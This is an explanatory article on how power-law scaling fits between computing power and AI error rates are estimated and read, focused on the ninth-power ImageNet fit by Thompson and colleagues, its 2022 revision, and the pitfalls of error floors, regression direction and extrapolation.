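# The ninth-power fit between computing power and AI performance, and what scaling fits can predict

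## Power-law fits and how to read their exponents

Researchers often plot the performance of many AI systems against the computation each one uses and fit a curve to the points. The best-known figure from such a fit is that halving an AI system's error takes about 500 times the computation. It comes from a curve that Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) fitted to 51 published image-recognition models in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They gave the 500-fold figure in a September 2021 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, and news sites such as Mind Matters (2021) and InfoQ (2021) repeated it.

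A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, so scores from different years and laboratories can be compared. ImageNet, the benchmark behind the 500-fold figure, is a large collection of photographs that a model has to sort into 1,000 classes. The error rate is the share of test items a model gets wrong. Researchers usually mean the top-1 error rate, for which the model's first choice has to match the label. For the more lenient top-5 rate, the label only has to be among the model's five best guesses.

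Compute is a count of arithmetic operations, in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as one addition or one multiplication). It can refer to training a model or to running it, and the two quantities are very different. The 2020 fit used the operations in a single pass through the network, which is roughly the work of classifying one image. This was expressed as a multiple of the operations needed by AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. In work on language models, compute normally means training compute. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) gives the usual approximation of six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

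An error rate suits language models less well, because most sentences have many acceptable continuations. Researchers instead score these models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Both loss and error rate have a floor above zero that no amount of compute removes, because some text is unpredictable for any reader and some test images have wrong labels.

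### Fitting the line

In a power law, one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. With E for the error rate and C for compute, the relation is

C = k × (1/E)^a

where k is a constant and a is the compute exponent. Whatever the starting point, halving E multiplies C by 2^a. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

log E = constant − (1/a) × log C

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Its slope is −1/a, so a steep line means a small compute exponent and cheap progress.

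Two models are enough to compute a slope. According to the *IEEE Spectrum* article, as Mind Matters quoted it, a 2018 model named NASNet-A had half of AlexNet's error rate and used more than 1,000 times as much computing. Dividing the logarithm of one half by the logarithm of 1,000 gives a slope of −0.10, or a compute exponent of 10. Another pair of models would give another number, though, so researchers use all the points at once. The standard method is least squares: among all straight lines, take the one with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. For their 51 models, Thompson and colleagues obtained

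log10 E = −0.51 − 0.11 × log10 C

with C in multiples of AlexNet's compute. The line puts the error rate of a typical model at 31% for AlexNet's compute, 24% for ten times as much, 19% for a hundred times and 14% for a thousand times. One divided by 0.11 is about 9, hence the "ninth power", and 2^9 is 512, hence the "500 times".

How closely the models follow the line is usually measured by R-squared, the share of the variation in log error that the line accounts for. It is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if compute doesn't help predict error. In the 2020 fit it is 0.43. The typical distance of a model from the line is 0.10 in logarithmic units, a factor of about 1.26 in the error rate. Ten times the compute changes the predicted log error by only 0.11, so the difference between a good and a mediocre design at the same compute was about as large as the effect of a tenfold increase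 in compute.

The slope is also uncertain, because a different sample of models would have given a different line. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that over many repeated samples, 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. It extends roughly two standard errors to either side of the estimate. With a standard error of 0.02 on the slope, Thompson and colleagues put the compute exponent between 7 and 13.9. Halving the error would then take between 128 and about 15,000 times the compute, though news reports gave only the figure of 500. The range is lopsided because the exponent is the reciprocal of the slope, and the compute multiple is 2 raised to that exponent.

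This kind of confidence interval assumes that the relation is a straight line. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys papers on scaling laws, which are fitted relations between performance and compute, data or model size. It warns that taking logarithms and running a linear regression is simple but makes a poor fit more likely. The floor is one reason for this.

### What a floor does to the slope

Suppose that error consists of a fixed floor plus a part that shrinks as a power of compute:

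E = floor + A × C^(−α)

Plotted against log C, the logarithm of this sum is nearly a straight line at first, then flattens as the floor makes up more of the total. For example, an invented family of classifiers might have a floor of 10% and a further 20 percentage points of error that shrink as C^(−1/4). The total error is 30% at the starting compute, 16.3% at a hundred times as much and 12% at ten thousand times. A line through the first two points has a compute exponent between 7 and 8, and a line through the last two has one of 15. The part above the floor follows the same fourth-power law throughout, so halving it always takes 16 times the compute. No amount of compute can halve the total error from 12%, because 6% is below the floor.

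Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the floor can easily make the fitted exponent α too small by more than a factor of two, which makes progress appear to require far more resources than it does. The floor is hard to estimate, though, because most of the models used in the fit are still well above it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, cautions that an error in the floor also distorts the exponent. It recommends checking the residuals, the gaps between the points and the curve. If they form a pattern instead of random scatter, the equation is probably wrong.

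The ninth-power fit has no floor, so "halving" refers to the whole error rate. Many language-model papers instead quote exponents for the excess loss, the part above the floor. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, derive that halving this excess requires scaling up by a factor of 2^(1/α). The arithmetic is the same, but the exponents describe different quantities, so comparing them directly is a mistake.

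### Which way the exponent runs

In a ninth-power fit, the compute required (C) grows as (1/E)^9, where E is the error rate, so error falls only as C^(−1/9). Ten times the compute cuts the error rate by about 23%, for instance from 20% to 15.5%, and doubling the compute cuts it by about 7%. Readers sometimes misread "ninth power" to mean that capability grows as the ninth power of compute, which would make a system a billion times better with ten times the compute. Some of the confusion comes from the wording. InfoQ reported that image classifiers "scale as a ninth-order polynomial", which doesn't specify what grows with what, although the 500-fold figure in the same sentence makes this clear. A higher compute exponent means that the same percentage cut in error requires more compute.

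Papers also write the same relation in two ways. Some give compute as a function of performance, with a large positive exponent, and others give error as a function of a resource, with a small negative exponent. Apart from the sign, each exponent is the reciprocal of the other. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) used the second form in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, with training data as the resource. They measured exponents between −0.07 and −0.35 across translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, where much of the earlier theory had predicted −0.5 or −1. Halving the error takes about 7 times the data at an exponent of −0.35, but about 20,000 times at −0.07.

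The table gives the arithmetic for four compute exponents that appear in the literature.

| Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the error | Cut in error from ten times the compute | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 times | 44% | Theoretical lower bound |
| 9 | 512 times | 23% | ImageNet error rate, 2020 fit |
| 12.5 | about 5,800 times | 17% | ImageNet error rate, 2022 revision |
| 20 | about 1 million times | 11% | Language-model loss |

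The fourth power comes from a rough theoretical argument in the 2020 study. Prediction error falls at best as one over the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes four times the data. If the number of parameters must grow in proportion to the data, the model also becomes four times as large. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it rises 16-fold. The 12.5 figure comes from the 2022 revision of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, which covers more models and counts training compute instead of the operations in one pass.

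The twentieth power comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's reading of a 2020 OpenAI paper on language models. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss and notes that it grows as the 1/20th power of compute. On the OpenAI paper's chart, reducing the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times the compute. This is hard to see at first because both axes are logarithmic and their ranges make the line run from one corner to the other. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Ord gave the same figure for the increase in compute needed to halve the "error that's remaining". That error is the loss, though a listener could easily mistake it for the share of wrong answers. Halving a model's loss does not in general halve the number of wrong answers it gives.

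### How much better, how much compute, and when

People use the same fitted curve to predict how much better a system will perform with a given amount of compute, how much compute it will take to reach a given target, and when someone will reach that target. The curve is more reliable for some of these predictions than for others.

A power-law fit is best at predicting performance at a given amount of compute, because that is what the regression estimates. This prediction changes only moderately across the confidence interval of the 2020 fit. Ten times the compute cuts the error rate by 28% if the exponent is 7, the low end of the interval, and by 15% if it is 13.9, the high end.

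The same line can be used to estimate the compute needed to reach a given error rate. Because the line is nearly flat, a small uncertainty in error becomes an enormous uncertainty in compute, so the same interval implies that halving the error takes 128 to 15,000 times the compute. A regression that predicts log compute from log error would also give a different line, since the slopes of the two regressions multiply to R-squared. With an R-squared of 0.43, fitting the 2020 data in that direction would have given a compute exponent of about 4 instead of 9 (the match with the theoretical bound is a coincidence). The 4 would describe how much compute the models at a given error rate used on average, while the 9 describes the average error rate of models at a given compute. The two exponents differ this much because the points are so scattered.

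Targets also tend to lie beyond anything yet built, so the answer requires extrapolation, which means extending the curve beyond its data. Zhao and Ren show that uncertainty about the exponent widens the forecast with each further order of magnitude. They also show that a power law holds only over a middle range, between the region where a model can do little better than guess and the floor. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested extrapolation with small language models. Their fits predicted the loss well about one order of magnitude beyond the data. When they extended fits from independent samples much further, the curves agreed near the data but then diverged, because the estimated floors varied widely. However, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), scaling laws have held across six orders of magnitude in model size, though they are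 still "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees".

Predicting a date from the curve requires knowing how fast compute grows and how fast better algorithms reduce the amount needed. Hestness and colleagues found that improved models lowered the whole error curve without changing its exponent, so forecasters can count such improvements as extra "effective compute". Forethought cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that compute was growing about fourfold a year and that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed by a factor of about three a year. A 512-fold increase takes four and a half years at the fourfold rate and two and a half at the combined twelvefold rate, with the exponent at nine in both cases.

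## The ninth-power result for image recognition

Neil Thompson, a research scientist at MIT, began the study behind the ninth-power fit after hearing talks by large technology companies. Synced (2020) quoted him as saying that even these companies' deep-learning models (neural networks with many layers) were outgrowing their enormous computing resources. Thompson wrote *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* with Kristjan Greenewald, Keeheon Lee and Gabriel Manso, and they released the first version in July 2020. The paper contains a theoretical argument about the minimum compute needed to improve performance, and regressions that estimate how much compute improvements took in practice.

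### The fourth-power minimum

The theoretical argument starts from the way error shrinks with more data. If someone measures a length n times and averages the results, the typical error of the average falls as 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many measurements. Statistical theory gives the same rate as the best that learning from n examples can achieve in general. If performance P is one divided by the error, and ∝ means "is proportional to", then

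P ∝ √n, so n ∝ P²

The next step concerns the size of the network. Deep learning tends to work well when a network has more parameters than training examples, which researchers call overparameterization. Older theory predicted that such a network would memorize its examples, noise included, and do badly on new ones. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, mostly avoids this. It adjusts the parameters in many small steps, and the solutions it finds tend to work on new data too. Noisy Student, the leading image classifier when the paper came out, had 480 million parameters and 1.2 million labelled training images. Thompson and colleagues infer that the number of parameters, N, must grow along with the data:

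N ∝ n ∝ P²

Training runs every example through the whole network, so its compute C is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples:

C ∝ N × n ∝ P² × P² = P⁴

Cutting the error to a tenth therefore takes at least 10,000 times the compute. Thompson and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and add that the true requirement may be higher.

The exponent of 4 depends on several assumptions, some weaker than others. One of the assumptions is that parameters grow in proportion to the data, but a network only needs more parameters than examples to stay overparameterized. Noisy Student had 400 parameters for every labelled image, so in principle its data could have grown several hundredfold before the network had to grow. With a network of fixed size, compute would rise only in proportion to the data, and the minimum exponent would be 2. The exponent of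 4 also depends on a constant number of passes through the training data and on there being no error floor, because the 1/√n rate applies only to the part of the error that more data can remove.

The minimum also depends on how error is measured. The derivation uses root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared gap between prediction and truth, whereas ImageNet results are error rates. Thompson and colleagues justify the switch in a footnote, saying that if each class is coded as a list of zeros with a single 1, the error rate can be related to the mean squared error. But with this coding every wrong answer adds the same amount of squared error, so the error rate is proportional to the mean squared error, not to its square root. If the root mean squared error falls as 1/√n, the error rate therefore falls as 1/n. Twice the data would halve it, and the minimum would again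 be a second power. In their 2022 revision, Thompson and colleagues state the condition more carefully, applying the bound to any measure that converges as 1/√n, including smooth losses averaged over the examples. An error rate isn't smooth, because each answer is either right or wrong. The fourth power is a sensible reference point for many losses, but nobody has shown it to be the minimum for ImageNet errors.

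Thompson and colleagues also ran a simulation to show why anyone would choose a method that needs so much compute. They simulated 1,000 data sets for a linear regression with 1,000 candidate variables, only 10 of which mattered. Of the four models they compared, an "oracle" model with exactly the right 10 variables needed 15 observations to reach a certain accuracy, while a flexible model with all 1,000 variables needed 1,500. This matches the theory that the error of ordinary regression with d variables and n observations is proportional to √(d/n), so a hundred times as many variables need a hundred times the data. Adding the lasso, a technique that pushes most coefficients to zero, cut the requirement to 175 observations. It saved much less compute, because the computer still had to estimate 1,000 coefficients.

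The remaining model represented an expert who had picked nine of the right variables and one wrong one. It learned quickly and then stopped improving, because no amount of data could make up for the missing variable. Thompson and colleagues see deep learning as the counterpart of the lasso model. It can overtake hand-built systems because nobody has to know in advance which variables matter, but it needs more data and compute to do so. The simulation illustrates this trade-off well, but it doesn't provide an exponent for real neural networks.

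### Fifty-one ImageNet models

The researchers searched the preprint archive arXiv and other benchmark sources and collected 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, machine translation and named-entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organizations in a text). They read the papers by hand and checked the results against Papers with Code, a website that lists published scores. Most of the papers were unusable because many gave no details of their compute. The main ImageNet regression has 51 models. For some of these models, the papers listed the number of parameters but not the number of operations, so the researchers estimated the operations from a second regression on models for which they knew both.

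These models gave the slope of −0.11, and so the ninth power. The 95% interval for the exponent, 7 to 13.9, accounts for chance variation between samples of models, but not for any difference between papers that report their operations and papers that don't.

This regression counts the operations in one pass through the network, so its exponent doesn't necessarily hold for training compute. Training compute is roughly the operations per pass, times the number of training images, times the number of rounds through them. If all 51 models had trained on the same images for the same number of rounds, training compute would be a constant multiple of operations per pass, and both would have the same exponent. If the larger networks trained on more images or for more rounds, training compute rose faster than operations per pass, and its exponent would be higher than 9. This may be one reason the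 2022 revision has an exponent of 12.5.

Thompson and colleagues compare the measured ninth power with the theoretical fourth power and suggest that the gap leaves room for better algorithms. There may well be room, but the gap doesn't measure it, because the fourth power describes training compute and the ninth describes operations per pass. In the theoretical derivation, the number of parameters grows as P², and operations per pass grow roughly with the number of parameters, so theexponent to compare with 9 is 2. The derivation also assumes that researchers improve a model by gathering more data, while ImageNet has a fixed set of labelled training images.

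Newer models tend to use more compute and also to have better designs, so a regression on compute alone could overstate the effect of compute. Thompson and colleagues checked for this by adding the year to the regression. The slope on compute stayed at −0.11, and R-squared rose from 43% to 55%. The coefficient on the year was −0.04, so the error rate fell by about 9% a year at constant compute. Dividing 0.11 by 0.04 gives 2.75, so about three years of better algorithms did as much as ten times the compute. That is faster than OpenAI's estimate, reported in VentureBeat's *MIT researchers warn that deep learning is approaching computational limits*, that the compute needed for a fixed level of ImageNet performance had halved every 16 months since 2012, or fallen by a factor of about five every three years. Thompson and colleagues caution that the yearly gain may apply mostly to models behind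 the leading edge, and that finding better algorithms may itself take more compute.

The researchers also fitted a line for the best models instead of the average ones, using a quantile regression that leaves about a tenth of the models below the line. That gave a compute exponent of 11. In another variant, they fitted the error rate itself, instead of its logarithm, against the logarithm of compute. In that fit, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the error rate by about six percentage points. R-squared was 36%, which isn't strictly comparable with the 43% because the 36% describes variation in the error rate and the 43% describes variation in its logarithm.

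This second equation is hard to distinguish from the power law over a moderate range of compute. At 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times AlexNet's compute, it gives error rates of 31%, 25%, 19% and 13%, while the power law gives 31%, 24%, 19% and 14%. At 100,000 times AlexNet's compute, the second equation gives about 1% and the power law about 9%. Thompson and colleagues preferred the power law but considered the alternative plausible, so they made cost projections with more than one type of equation.

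### Hardware burden and the other benchmarks

Outside ImageNet, too few papers reported operations per pass. More of them described the machines they had used, so Thompson and colleagues built a second measure, which they call hardware burden:

hardware burden = number of processors × operations per second × running time

The hardware burden is an estimate of training compute. Where a paper named a chip but not its speed, the researchers looked up the manufacturer's figure, such as 10,609 billion operations per second for an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti. The estimate is rough because processors reach different fractions of their rated speed in practice. For each benchmark, the researchers regressed the logarithm of the error (the distance from a perfect score) on the logarithm of the hardware burden.

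| Benchmark | Task | Models | Slope | Compute exponent | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Image classification | 13 | −0.07 | about 14 | 45% |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Question answering | 16 | −0.13 | 7.7 | 68% |
| MS COCO | Object detection | 33 | −0.02 | about 50 | 29% |
| CoNLL 2003 | Named-entity recognition | 13 | −0.02 | about 50 | 42% |
| WMT 2014 | English–French translation | 13 | −0.02 | about 50 | 52% |

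They also tried English–German translation, but the models varied too little in compute for a useful fit. Hardly any papers on speech recognition or on two smaller image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, gave the necessary details.

The theoretical fourth power should be compared with the ImageNet exponent of 14, since both refer to training compute. That exponent is very uncertain, because the slope has a standard error of 0.02, and two standard errors on either side give exponents from roughly 9 to more than 30. Thirteen models are too few to determine whether training compute follows a steeper law than operations per pass.

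An exponent of 50 would mean that halving the error takes about a quadrillion times the compute. The exact number is uncertain because the paper prints slopes to only two decimal places, so −0.02 can stand for anything from −0.015 to −0.025, or exponents from 40 to 67. The scoring also pushes these exponents up. BLEU, the translation score, measures how closely a translation overlaps with a human reference version and equals 1 only if the two are identical. Thompson and colleagues note that even a human translator may not reach 1. A good part of the "error" is then impossible to remove, which inflates the fitted exponent. The object-detection score has a similar problem. It averages results over increasingly strict standards for how well the system's boxes match the true ones, so a system can find every object and still lose points for drawing the boxes slightly off.

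In a small sample, a few models can also determine the slope. In August 2020, a reviewer on the blog blumx116 pointed to a plot in the paper where the positive relation came almost entirely from three outliers with very high compute. Among the models with the least compute, scores tended to be lower with more compute. The reviewer had little doubt that compute had driven much of the field's progress, but thought the data might be too sparse to be useful. The reviewer also wondered whether the results were compatible with the loss curves that OpenAI had just published for its language model GPT-3. The review mistakenly described the paper's first measure as the operations used to train the model, an easy mistake that the study's later publicity encouraged.

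### The *IEEE Spectrum* article

*Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021) retells the study for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. It summarizes the fourth-power argument, then gives the ninth power and the 500-fold figure, which the authors call "a devastatingly high price".

The magazine version simplifies the paper in ways that make the result look firmer than it was. Thompson and colleagues mention data from more than 1,000 papers, but not that the ImageNet line is based on 51 models. They also leave out the confidence interval and the R-squared. They write that requirements had grown with "at least the ninth power", although the paper's interval went down to the seventh. They later refer to training cost as "what we've described so far", although the ninth power came from operations per pass.

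Training NASNet-A took roughly 1,000 times as much computing as training AlexNet. Better hardware accounted for only a factor of six. The remaining factor of about 170 came from using more processors or running them longer, which increased the cost.

Thompson and colleagues also used the curve to estimate the cost of much lower error rates, including $100 billion for a model with 5% error. They asked whether it was reasonable to extrapolate so far and answered "Yes and no." They considered the extrapolation unreasonable as a forecast, because researchers would find cheaper methods or give up long before spending that much, but defended it as a way to show how much more efficient the field would need to become. Newspapers and websites could easily drop this qualification. The dollar figures also drew criticism. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022)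 objected that the projected energy use relied on faulty estimates from another paper. That criticism applies to the conversion from compute to energy and doesn't affect the exponent.

In November 2021 the website AIhub (2021) published a conversation about the article among four researchers, Tom Dietterich, Stephen Hanson, Sabine Hauert and Sarit Kraus. Dietterich called the article "very misleading" about hardware. He recalled Thompson and colleagues writing that nobody was using specialized chips such as Google's tensor processing units, and he objected that Google ran all its computation on them. This was a misreading, because Thompson and colleagues list Google's chips among the approaches already in use. They describe analog, neuromorphic, optical and quantum hardware as having had little impact so far.

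Hanson thought the article "way too premature". He recalled that neural networks couldn't handle hard problems in the 1980s and that he had felt a reckoning coming. He saw no sign of one in 2021, and he expected costs to fall as researchers learned to make networks smaller. He also took the article as a prediction of an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, though Thompson and colleagues had written more mildly of "much slower progress" if methods didn't change.

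Dietterich largely agreed with the article's main point. He described the period as an age of brute force that was "definitely hitting diminishing returns". He attributed this to a lack of theory. Nobody understood why such oversized networks worked, so nobody knew which parts of the computation were redundant. He expected theory to catch up and said he would be amazed if people were still spending this kind of money in ten years. Halfway through that decade, spending has risen enormously. MacKenzie (2026), in *AI's Scale*, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that data centres will cost $2.9 trillion worldwide between 2025 and 2028.

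Dietterich also suggested that someone with a problem that wasn't urgent might wait a couple of years for better techniques and then need less computing. Based on the regression with a year term, waiting two years would have been roughly equivalent to using five times the compute. Kraus was more concerned about students, who now need a huge number of experiments to show that a new algorithm beats the old ones. She had heard that reproducing a single graph from a DeepMind paper would cost about $100,000. Hauert pointed out that training a model might save as much energy as it used if, for example, better weather forecasts led people to heat their homes less. None of the four questioned the exponent or mentioned the regression behind it.

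### Dependable gains and rising costs

People have drawn two different lessons from the ninth-power fit. One is that more compute reliably improves performance, and the other is that improving performance this way is becoming too expensive. Thompson and colleagues held both views, as did Aude Oliva, the director of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, where Greenewald worked. In MIT Better World's *Shrinking Deep Learning's Carbon Footprint*, Oliva credited deep learning with the recent revolution in AI and called its growing energy use and emissions "untenable".

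The evidence for the first lesson is that models with more compute had lower error on average, even after Thompson and colleagues adjusted for the year. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Thompson and two coauthors found a similar dependence in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power, together with the changes in algorithms needed to use it, accounted for half or more of all improvement. Epoch AI writes in *AI scaling* that, for AI as a whole, training with more compute, power and data "has consistently led to better performance".

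The ImageNet regression supports this only for averages. If the scatter around the line follows a normal distribution, a model with ten times the compute of another would have the lower error rate about 78% of the time, and a model with a hundred times the compute about 94% of the time. A regression on published models also can't prove that compute caused the improvement, even with a year term, because a group that can afford more processors can probably also afford more engineers to tune its models. Training runs in which researchers change only the scale are much better evidence of causation.

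On the ninth-power line, halving the error twice takes about 262,000 times as much compute, and halving it three times takes about 134 million times as much. Cheaper hardware can offset some of the added expense, but in the 2010s it offset only a small part. Compute in the largest systems grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019, far faster than chips improved. AlexNet trained on two graphics processors for five to six days, or about 11 processor-days. Seven years later, Noisy Student trained on about 1,000 of Google's specialized chips for six days, or about 6,000 processor-days on much faster processors.

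Thompson and colleagues gave examples of costs already changing researchers' decisions. DeepMind's researchers didn't try multiple designs for an important component of their StarCraft II system, because the training would have cost too much. OpenAI spent more than $4 million training GPT-3, then found a mistake in it and left it uncorrected. Thompson and colleagues wrote in an MIT research brief that the field would have to improve performance without more computing power, or performance would stagnate.

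The same disagreement has carried over to language models. MacKenzie quotes a February 2025 blog post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that arbitrary amounts of money seem to buy "continuous and predictable gains". In the same passage, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it. MacKenzie points to the word "log" because it means that each equal gain takes more resources than the last. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) extends the argument to the compute used to run models. If that compute can substitute for training compute, as one popular model assumes, increasing it exponentially would also bring diminishing returns. The paper allows that this compute might turn out to be different in kind.

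The regression can't show whether the next improvement is worth its price, because it includes neither the cost of compute nor the value of fewer errors to the buyer. According to Thompson and colleagues, a large European supermarket chain dropped a deep-learning system that had markedly improved its predictions of what customers would buy, because executives judged it too expensive to train and run. AI companies facing the same curve may reasonably decide that further improvement is worth the cost. MacKenzie suggests that many of them expect the company with the best model to take most of the market, even if its lead is small, and that some hope small gains will add up to a sudden qualitative change.

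## Why the exponent changes with the data and the regression

In July 2022, Thompson and colleagues released a revised version of their paper with more models and a different measure of compute. The benchmark and the type of equation were the same, but the exponent for ImageNet rose from 9 to about 12. Halving the error rate now appeared to take around 5,000 times the compute instead of about 500.

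### What changed in 2022

The new search covered 1,527 papers. It found 208 models for ImageNet, 80 of which were described in enough detail to calculate their compute. The researchers now counted the operations in all of pre-training, main training and fine-tuning, rather than those in a single pass.

The new line has a slope of −0.082 and an R-squared of 71%, and the 95% interval for the exponent runs from 10.6 to 14.1. The text of the revised paper gives the exponent as 12.5, while its table of results has 12.1. The higher figure comes from rounding the slope to −0.08 before taking the reciprocal. This rounding raises the estimated compute needed to halve the error from about 4,400 times the original amount to about 5,800 times.

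| Data | Regression | Models | Exponent | 95% interval | Compute to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Operations per pass | 51 | 9 | 7 to 13.9 | about 500 times |
| 2020 | Same, with the year added | 51 | 9 | not given | about 500 times |
| 2020 | Same, line for the best tenth | 51 | 11 | not given | about 2,000 times |
| 2022 | Training operations | 80 | 12.1 | 10.6 to 14.1 | about 4,400 times |
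| 2022 | Same, with the year added | 80 | 15.5 | 13.3 to 18.5 | about 46,000 times |
| 2022 | Same, line for the best tenth | 80 | 11.9 | 10.6 to 13.5 | about 3,800 times |
| 2022 | Hardware burden | 104 | 10.8 | 9.5 to 12.3 | about 1,800 times |

Going by the published statistics, one standard deviation in the 2020 data was roughly a factor of 6 in compute and 1.35 in error rate. In the 2022 data, it was roughly a factor of 9 in compute and only 1.24 in error rate. The 2022 models varied more in compute but less in error rate, which means a higher exponent.

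It is harder to tell how much of this change came from the new models and how much from the new way of counting. In one comparison with other studies, Thompson and colleagues went back to operations per pass, because those studies didn't report enough to calculate training operations, and gave the exponent for the whole field as 12.2. If they got that number from a new fit, the new way of counting made almost no difference and the new models explain nearly all of the change. But 12.2 is also one divided by 0.082, so they may have reused the main estimate.

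The 2020 interval contains the 2022 estimate, but the 2022 interval doesn't contain the 2020 estimate. These results are consistent because the intervals cover only chance variation between samples, not the choice of compute measure or equation. Within the 2022 data, using hardware burden gives an exponent of 10.8 and adding the year gives 15.5, and their intervals don't overlap.

The exponents for the other benchmarks also changed. The exponent for object detection fell from about 50 to 16, and the one for named-entity recognition fell from about 50 to 37, with an interval from 20 to 200. The exponent for question answering rose from 7.7 to 10.5, but the researchers had also switched from a score that gives partial credit for overlapping answers in 2020 to one that counts only exact matches in 2022. They gave no exponent for translation in 2022 because the models varied too little in compute.

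### Adding the year

In both versions, the researchers also ran the regression with a year term:

log E = constant + b × log C + c × year

Here b reflects differences between models from the same year that used different amounts of compute, and c reflects differences between models from different years that used the same amount.

Adding the year left the 2020 slope at −0.11 but moved the 2022 slope from −0.082 to −0.065. A rule of least squares explains the difference:

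slope without the year = b + c × (years newer per tenfold compute)

The last term is the average difference in age between models whose compute differs by a factor of ten. With c at −0.022, the 2022 figures imply that a model with ten times the compute was about nine months newer. The simple slope therefore combined the effects of more compute and nine months of better methods. In the 2020 data, the two slopes agree to two decimal places, so models with ten times the operations per pass were at most about three months newer.

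The choice of exponent depends on how one expects methods to change. The exponent of 12 describes how error fell while the field both increased its compute and improved its methods. The exponent of 15.5 is an estimate of how error would fall if compute increased but methods stayed fixed at those of a single year.

The two versions give nearly the same trade-off between time and compute. The ratio c/b is 0.34 for 2022 and 0.36 for 2020, so in both versions three years of other progress was worth about ten times as much compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given error rate halved every 10 or 11 months.

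Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, reached a similar rate with a different equation. They extended the 2020 data to 124 models and gave the number of training images its own term. For accurate models, their equation is close to

error ≈ A × compute^(−0.154) + B × images^(−0.063)

where A and B shrink every year as methods improve. They estimated that the compute needed halves every nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months. Over three years that is a factor of 16, but the interval allows anything from less than 3 to about 500. The compute term has an exponent of one divided by 0.154, or 6.5. This is well below 12 because it applies only to the part of the error that compute can remove. The equation attributes the rest to a shortage of images.

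Both studies assume that methods improved at a constant rate. Erdil and Besiroglu chose this because they had too few models from the early years to estimate each year separately, and they warn against concluding that the pace was constant. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses three periods instead of a yearly trend to analyse the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, progress shared across developers raised scores as much as 7.5 times the compute would have. All of this gain came between the first and second periods. Among only the 122 models from ten major developers, the gain was about 2.2 times, which is not statistically distinguishable from no gain.

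A yearly term also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this with two language model designs, the LSTM and the Transformer, which largely replaced it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If newer designs help most at large scale, and newer models are also larger, a regression with a single yearly rate will count some of the improvement from better design as an effect of compute.

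### Average models and the best models

Someone planning a new model may care more about what the best models achieve than about the average. The quantile regression for the best tenth gives a model below the line (one with a lower error rate than predicted) nine times as much weight as a model the same distance above it, so only about a tenth of the models end up below.

In the 2020 data, the exponent was 11 for the best tenth of models and 9 for the average. That suggested that progress required a larger increase in computing power for the leading models than for the rest. The gap nearly disappeared in the 2022 data, where the exponents were 11.9 and 12.1. It may never have been real, because a tenth of 51 models is only about five, and a few unusual ones can change the slope of the fitted line.

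Larger data sets allow much stricter definitions of "best". In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues used several thousand language models and six benchmarks to fit the curve below which 98% of models score. They wanted to know what score a model can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute and good post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or solve particular kinds of problems. An average would mix good post-training with bad, and the highest score at each level of compute would be too sensitive to outliers.

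To test whether such a curve holds for later models, Zhang and colleagues fitted it to models from one period and checked how many models from the next period scored below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, too many of the newer models scored above the curve, so it underestimated what was attainable. They caution that the true limit could be higher than the curve if a family of models that does better at the same compute is rare in the data.

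### Predicting error or predicting compute

All of these regressions predict error from compute. Predicting compute from error would lower the 2020 exponent from 9 to about 4, because the two slopes multiply to R-squared. To see why they do, let r be the correlation between log error and log compute, and let s_E and s_C be their standard deviations. Then

slope of log E on log C = r × s_E / s_C

slope of log C on log E = r × s_C / s_E

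The product of the two slopes is r², or R-squared, because the standard deviations cancel. For the 2022 data, the second slope is therefore 0.712/0.082, or 8.7, so halving the error would correspond to about 400 times the compute instead of 4,400.

The exponent is lower in this direction because models with very low error tend to have both a lot of compute and an unusually good design. The design also reduced their error, so they used less compute than an average design would have needed to reach the same error.

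A laboratory that knows its budget and has no reason to expect an exceptional design should predict error from compute, while a historian who wants to know how much compute the record-setting models typically used should do the reverse. Neither regression gives the minimum compute needed to reach a target error, because that depends on the best available design.

### Errors in the compute figures

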